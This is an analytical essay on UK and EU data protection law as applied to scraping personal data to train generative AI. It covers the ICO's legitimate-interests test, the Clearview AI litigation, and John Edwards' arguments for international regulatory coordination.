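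The ICO's *Generative AI first call for evidence* treated legitimate interests as the only realistic basis for training generative AI on scraped personal data. A developer that relies on it must pass a three-part test:

- Purpose: the developer needs a legitimate and specific interest. Commercial gain can qualify. A developer that claims a wider benefit to society has to show that the benefit is real.
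- Necessity: the developer must need the scraped data for that purpose. The ICO initially thought that most generative AI training was possible only with large-scale scraping.
- Balance: people's interests must not override the developer's. Scraping counts against the developer here because it is "invisible processing", meaning that people don't know it is happening and so can't exercise their rights.

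The balance also depends on how the developer releases the model. A company that runs a model on its own platform can monitor and restrict its use, but one that has given away copies may be unable to show that the promised benefits occurred.

The ICO also said, separately from the test, that scraping is unlawful under data protection law if it infringes other law, such as copyright or contract law. A host's terms of use can therefore affect whether scraping is lawful under the UK GDPR, if they form a binding contract.

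Edwards presented this view cautiously in a speech that February. He said legitimate interests "may be valid", but only if the developer passes all three parts of the test. He called these the office's "initial thoughts".

The ICO received 93 responses on this topic, and the creative industries were the largest group. Of the 31 people and organisations that used its survey, 19 agreed with its analysis. In December 2024 it published its conclusions in *The lawful basis for web scraping to train generative AI models*, where it explained why the other five bases fail:

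- Consent: the developer has no relationship with the people whose data it scrapes, and they could hardly withdraw consent if removal meant retraining the model.
- Contract: these people have no contract with the developer.
- Legal obligation: no law requires developers to scrape.
- Vital interests: training a model does not save anyone's life.
- Public task: commercial developers have no official function that includes scraping, and public bodies are very unlikely to have one.

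The argument about consent is sound, but it also counts against legitimate interests, because the UK GDPR lets people object when an organisation relies on that basis. If retraining is too expensive when someone withdraws consent, it is also too expensive when someone objects. The ICO addressed this through the balancing test, which it said developers are "likely to struggle" to pass if their poor transparency leaves people unable to exercise their rights. That solves only part of the problem, because transparency doesn't remove anyone's data from a trained model.

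The ICO changed its position most on necessity. Developers had argued that they needed scraped data for its volume, and that its variety reduced bias and error. Publishers and others in the creative industries replied that developers could license data that publishers had collected openly. The ICO concluded that the question was not settled, and that developers must explain why they can't use another source. *ICO Gen AI consultation response*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, described the new position as "more robust". The change moves the burden of proof to developers, which seems right, since they know what data their models need. But the existence of some licensed datasets doesn't prove that a developer could train a large general-purpose model on them alone, and the ICO did not claim that it did.

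The ICO received theoretical proposals and prototypes for technical safeguards, but too little verifiable evidence to judge whether the measures worked. It also found that many developers were not telling people about their use of scraped data, which Article 14 of the UK GDPR requires them to do. Stephen Almond, an ICO executive director, wrote of "a serious lack of transparency" (Almond (2024), in *Generative AI developers, it's time to tell people*).

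### Changes since December 2024

In February 2026 the UK GDPR gained a seventh lawful basis, "recognised legitimate interest". A&O Shearman's *New and updated UK guidance on recognised legitimate interest* distinguishes it from ordinary legitimate interests. The new basis covers only purposes listed in the legislation, such as national security, crime prevention and safeguarding vulnerable people. Commercial AI training isn't among them, so developers must still meet the three-part test for ordinary legitimate interests. In May, the law firm EM Law (2026) found that the ICO's position on scraping appeared unchanged.

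By then the ICO was applying that position to individual companies. In March it was questioning 11 major developers about their compliance, according to its *AI and biometrics strategy update* (2026). On 8 October, after Edwards had left and the Information Commission had replaced the ICO, the regulator announced that ten of them had changed their practices or promised to. The ten were Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. The regulator had paused its work with the eleventh, xAI, because of the formal investigation into Grok, according to Stan's *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (2026).

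The changes affect how companies explain their use of personal data more than how they collect it. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* (2026), Anthropic updated its privacy policy for people who don't use its products, and Apple said it would add its training purposes and exclusion filters to its legitimate interests assessment. At least Apple evidently still relies on legitimate interests. In the same announcement, the regulator acknowledged that current training practices "present technical challenges" for compliance with UK law, and said it was raising these "boundaries of the law" with the government. Its predecessor, the ICO, had told developers in 2024 to prove that they complied, but two years later the new regulator doubted whether the usual way of training models fits the law.

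Sensitive data is the hardest case. Article 9 of the GDPR, in both its UK and EU versions, prohibits the use of data about matters such as health, religion or sexuality unless a specific condition applies. In *Mind the gap* (2026), which compares the British and European positions, Jameson observed that no condition fits model training neatly. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board suggested in draft guidelines that the prohibition might not cover sensitive data that a developer collects incidentally. Any exception would depend on the individual case, and developers would have to meet several conditions, including not intending to collect such data.

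The same draft, the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), connects the duties of hosts and scrapers more closely than the joint statements did. To collect no more data than they need, developers could leave out websites that "clearly oppose the scraping". According to Rijo's *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt* (2026), a site can signal its opposition with a CAPTCHA or a robots.txt file, which lists the pages that bots should avoid. A developer whose bot could get past a host's defences would then still have to justify ignoring them. The consultation on the draft closed on 30 October, and the guidelines will not bind the UK.

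Regulations in force since 12 May 2026 require the ICO to write a statutory code of practice on AI. Arnold & Porter does not expect the code to take effect until 2027 (*The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code*, 2026). Like the Children's code, it will then carry more weight in court than the ICO's conclusions of December 2024 or either scraping statement.

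## Edwards' case for international coordination, and how it has fared

Between May 2022 and September 2025, in speeches, interviews and press comments, Edwards gave four reasons for working with regulators abroad: companies work across borders, regulators had been too slow with social media, the UK could connect different legal traditions, and some questions are too big for one country.

### Global companies and national powers

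Edwards made the first argument on 23 May 2022, less than five months into the job, when his office fined the facial recognition company Clearview AI. In the press notice (ICO, 2022), he said that people expect respect for their personal information "regardless of where in the world their data is being used", and so "global companies need international enforcement". He was meeting European regulators in Brussels that week.

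The ICO held this view before he arrived. His predecessor, Elizabeth Denham, said in November 2021 that "our regulatory work must be international too", in the Australian privacy regulator's notice about the same company (OAIC, 2021). She was more careful about what this involved, adding that it did not mean "sharing the same laws or approaches".

Her qualification points to the main objection, which is that no international body can fine a company for breaking privacy law. Edwards was describing national regulators who help each other, and each still has to win its case under its own country's law.

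### Clearview AI, from joint investigation to the Court of Appeal

Clearview built a searchable database from photographs it had scraped. A customer, such as a police force, uploads a picture of someone and gets back similar faces, with links to the pages they came from. In 2021 the OAIC cited reports of more than three billion images. Six months later the ICO put the number above 20 billion.

| Date | Step | Who acted |
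|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | Investigation opens | ICO and OAIC together |
| November 2021 | Ruling that Clearview broke Australian law, with an order to stop collecting and to delete | OAIC |
| May 2022 | Fine of £7,552,800 and an enforcement notice | ICO |
| October 2023 | Clearview wins its appeal | First-tier Tribunal |
| October 2025 | ICO wins on three of four grounds | Upper Tribunal |
| December 2025 | Clearview gets permission for a further appeal | UK courts |

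The two regulators gathered evidence together but decided separately what to do with it. They had finished the joint investigation before Edwards took office.

The ICO found that Clearview had no lawful reason for collecting the images, did not tell people about it, had no process to stop it keeping the data indefinitely, and failed to meet the stricter rules for biometric data. When members of the public asked whether they were in the database, Clearview asked them for more personal information, including photographs. The ICO thought this might have discouraged people from objecting.

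The litigation has mostly been about whether UK law applied to Clearview. Clearview is an American company, and by the time of the tribunal hearing it was selling only to police and security agencies outside the UK and the EU, and to those agencies' contractors.

That raised two issues, one of which is geographical. UK data protection law covers a company with no UK office if its use of data relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK. A search that turns up pictures of a woman from Leeds at a protest, at work and on holiday plausibly counts as monitoring. The First-tier Tribunal accepted that Clearview's processing was related to such monitoring by its customers.

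The other issue is who those customers were. Countries do not normally regulate how other countries run their police and security services. The First-tier Tribunal reasoned that Clearview's work for foreign agencies therefore fell outside the law, so the ICO had no power to issue the fine or the notice. The Upper Tribunal disagreed, holding that a private company is not exempt from the law just because it sells to foreign governments.

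In his London speech of 25 February 2026, Edwards saw "little chance" of a resolution to the Clearview case before he left. A victory for the ICO in the Court of Appeal would not end the case, because the Upper Tribunal had sent it back to the First-tier Tribunal, which would still have to decide whether Clearview broke the law and whether the fine was right.

Cooperation with Australia could not have prevented any of this. Australian investigators could help establish what Clearview did, but they could not change which companies UK law covers. The fine would not be easy to collect either, because American courts have traditionally declined to enforce other countries' penalties and Clearview no longer serves UK organisations.

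The ruling may matter more for other companies. Edwards pointed to its "wider implications for issues of jurisdiction over foreign companies". Those implications are uncertain for AI developers, because training a language model on scraped pages is not obviously monitoring anyone's behaviour. OpenAI had already argued in Italy that it did no such monitoring before ChatGPT's release.

Edwards still thought the Clearview case had been worth bringing. He said the ICO "absolutely should" use litigation, but called it "resource intensive, and slow" and said it often fails to give industry or the public answers when they need them. In 2022 he had presented the case as proof that regulators need each other, but by 2026 he was presenting it as a lesson in choosing enforcement tools carefully, and he did not mention the Australians.

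### Regulators were late on social media

In Tokyo on 22 June 2023, the day after the G7 authorities issued their statement on generative AI, Edwards said the commissioners were keen not to "miss this essential moment". He said they had missed the equivalent moment when companies were building the business models behind social media and online advertising. "We are here and watching," he added, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

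Edwards returned to the comparison that autumn in an interview with the news service MLex at the GPA's meeting in Bermuda. *In cases like Snap AI chatbot, Edwards seeks ‘agile enforcement’* (Swift, 2023) only paraphrases this part of the interview. He made the same point in London on 28 February 2024, saying "we will not miss the boat on AI".

When Edwards said "we" in London, he meant the ICO, not the assembled commissioners he had meant in Tokyo. The partners he named were all British: the competition authority, the financial regulator and the communications regulator, Ofcom. His argument is really about speed, and a regulator can often move faster alone than with fifteen others who must all accept the same wording.

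Edwards explained his case for international coordination most fully in September 2025 at TechLaw.Fest, a legal technology conference in Singapore. In an interview with Thomas and Lee for the website LawTech.Asia, he referred to the Collingridge dilemma, which Singapore's chief justice had raised the day before. The dilemma is that a new technology's harms are hard to predict, but by the time they are visible, the technology is hard to regulate. Edwards gave children's experience of social media as his example.

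Early statements bind nobody, so a developer could read the G7's list of concerns in June 2023 and carry on as before. Edwards partly answered this objection when he told Thomas and Lee that the ICO's papers on generative AI gave developers certainty and set "a baseline for enforcement should the need arise". His answer works reasonably well for the ICO's own papers, since the ICO enforces the law that they interpret, but less well for a G7 text that leaves open which legal ground a developer needs.

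The Collingridge dilemma also affects anyone who writes early, because the harms are still hard to predict. Edwards came close to conceding this in Singapore. "The ink is barely dry on these papers," he said, and AI agents were already making it harder to identify the controller, the organisation legally responsible for a use of personal data. A chatbot's controller might be its developer or the business using it, but he said it is harder still to tell who is responsible and who must inform people when an agent passes data between several services. He thought such problems were pressing but solvable.

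Regulators spoke up sooner on generative AI than they had on social media, and some acted. Italy's regulator issued its order against OpenAI four months after ChatGPT's release, and the ICO intervened over a chatbot that Snap, the company behind Snapchat, was offering to children under 13. Each authority acted alone, using national powers.

### A bridge for regulators, or a gateway for business

Edwards first made a diplomatic argument about the UK's position, telling Swift in Bermuda, "We have potential to act as a bridge between different data protection traditions." According to Swift's summary of his reasoning, UK privacy law is close to Europe's, but the UK's interpretation of it is partly influenced by the US and the Pacific Rim.

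This argument has some merit, and Edwards' years in New Zealand suited him to the role. But the scraping statements of 2023 and 2024 suggest that one regulator acting as a bridge can do little to bring others together. The US Federal Trade Commission and the Irish authority did not join either statement, although the ICO signed both.

In Singapore two years later, Edwards told Thomas and Lee that companies had complained during his recent tour of the US West Coast that they could not tell whether European regulators would ban their products. He made them a commercial offer to come to the UK first and use the ICO's sandbox, where companies test new products with the regulator's advice. The ICO would give them "a clear guide" to how UK and other regional regulators would view the technology, so they could then enter the EU with more assurance. He expected this to work because "our EU regulatory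 colleagues will consider the ICO's positions seriously".

EU regulators may well consider the ICO's views, but they do not have to follow them. The ICO has had no vote on the European Data Protection Board since Brexit, and its advice does not protect a company from an order by the Irish or French regulator. According to Jameson, British and European expectations of AI developers were broadly aligned by October 2026, but they differed in practical details such as the documents developers must keep and the treatment of sensitive data.

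After leaving the ICO's sandbox, a developer would still have to satisfy European regulators on matters such as sensitive data. According to Jameson, the European board's draft exception for incidental collection sets three conditions besides lack of intent: the processing must resemble what a search engine does, it must have been genuinely difficult to know beforehand whether the scraper would capture such data, and the developer must take measures to stop the data spreading. A favourable opinion from the ICO would not establish any of these points for a European regulator.

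Edwards also told his interviewers that the ICO had suggested a power to disapply parts of the law for an organisation, so that it could test a product with confidence. That might be useful within the UK, but it looks counterproductive as preparation for the EU market, where a product tested with some of the rules suspended would have to comply with all of them.

The offer makes the UK a rival for business. Edwards called regulatory certainty a "compelling advantage" for the UK and linked it to the British government's growth agenda. He contrasted it with companies' doubts about the EU, which he described as hard to do business in. But the following week he signed the statement on trustworthy data governance in Seoul alongside French and Irish regulators.

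A regulator can cooperate and compete with other regulators in good faith. Early advice on a law derived from the GDPR should help a company prepare for the GDPR itself, and European regulators might welcome better-prepared companies. The danger is that regulators start competing to be the one companies approach first by being the most accommodating. Edwards recognised the related risk of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises, but in this interview he did not explain how the ICO would guard against it while courting the same companies.

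### Questions too large for one country

In the Singapore interview, Edwards also asked when developers may train AI on "proprietary intellectual property", such as books and news articles. He said that such questions "cannot be resolved by individual countries" and wanted to raise them to "the international plane".

Edwards compared the situation to Napster, the file-sharing service that disrupted the music business around 2000. He told Thomas and Lee that the aim was to keep the benefits of models trained on the world's knowledge while paying creators fairly. He doubted that lawsuits would achieve this quickly. Anthropic had just agreed a large settlement with authors, but Edwards noted that it depended on the company's use of pirated copies and left the broader question open. The New York Times' case against OpenAI and the Getty Images cases were unresolved.

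Getty's claim against Stability AI in London gives Edwards some support. During the trial in 2025, Getty dropped its complaint about the training itself because it lacked evidence that any of it had taken place in the UK. If a developer can choose where to train, one country's copyright law can fail to cover the training, which is what creators most object to.

Edwards thought data protection was "in a similar space". He recalled a European colleague telling him about a country that had decided to train a language model entirely at home. To respect privacy, its developers would use data about a person only if they had a Wikipedia page. Edwards suspected this "might be impracticable". It is also an odd test of privacy, since people do not choose whether to have a Wikipedia page.

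Edwards' own remarks point to the difficulty with his proposal. He said that parliamentary sovereignty remains "at the core" in each jurisdiction, and that American technology firms had aligned themselves with a new "US exceptionalism", which people interpret as a wish to export American regulatory standards. He also described a "cultural battle" over free speech, which has primacy under the US constitution but is qualified in other countries. An international agreement requires governments to accept limits on what they do at home, and by his account the US government, which has the most important AI companies in its jurisdiction, was becoming less willing to do so.

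Edwards replied that "revision back to sovereignty will not be the answer", because separate national rules lose economies of scale. That is a good reason to want an agreement, but it does not show how to reach one. He said regulators and governments should "identify commonalities" instead of fencing off their differences, but he named no treaty, forum, negotiating body or timetable, and he admitted that what this means in practice "is yet to be determined".

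A joint statement could not fill the gap, because data protection authorities cannot rewrite copyright law or commit their governments to a treaty. The Seoul signatories had not even settled the narrower privacy question of which legal ground allows training.

### What one regulator obtained from ten developers

Meanwhile, the ICO also took the more modest approach of contacting companies itself. In 2025, under Edwards, it set up a programme to supervise developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which many AI products run. It chose eleven companies based on their risk of breaking the rules, their share of the UK market and their use of higher-risk training data, according to *ICO secures data protection changes from 10 AI developers, turns to agents* (Stan, 2026).

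This programme produced the changes that the ICO announced in October 2026, almost four months after Edwards resigned. According to DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026), the changes were clearer information about the use of personal data, better ways for people to exercise their rights, and tougher assessments of safeguards. For instance, Privacy Laws & Business reported that Anthropic's updated policy for non-users now explains why the company processes their data at each stage of building a model.

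The regulator got this through scrutiny and negotiation, and announced no fines or enforcement notices against the ten. It asked each developer to identify a lawful basis for training, be meaningfully open about it, let people use their rights, and show that its safeguards materially reduce risk. *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026) quotes the regulator's accompanying warning that, where organisations expose people to avoidable harm, "we will intervene". Its formal investigation of the eleventh company, xAI, showed that it could do so, and it was also investigating the company that runs X.

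These results deserve some caution because the regulator was reporting its own success, and "made or committed to make" covers both finished changes and promises. The regulator is monitoring whether the companies keep those promises. Improving a privacy notice also does not change the training data.

The accounts by DIGIT, Poireault and Stan mention no foreign regulator. Other authorities may still have helped indirectly, because by 2026 the ICO was dealing with companies they had already pressed on the same points. The Italian regulator's vice-president told the Tokyo audience that OpenAI published a privacy notice for users worldwide after Italy's order in 2023. Canadian regulators ruled against ChatGPT five months before the British announcement.

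Ten developers acted within about two years, while the Clearview case was still undecided more than five years after the joint investigation began. This doesn't show that national action works better than international action, because the ICO fined Clearview under national powers too, and Australia's help did not cause the delay. The companies' incentives differed far more than the legal route did. The ten developers want to keep selling in the UK, and the ICO had picked them partly for their size there. Clearview had already left the UK, so it had little to gain from cooperating and strong reason to contest jurisdiction.

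Edwards' claim about cross-border enforcement is therefore strongest for the companies that national persuasion can't reach, but it is also hardest to put into practice with them. Persuasion did not extend to the training methods of the ten companies it could reach. When the regulator raised those methods with the British government, it said a solution would need industry, regulators and government to work together, according to DIGIT. It did not call for the international agreement Edwards had wanted.
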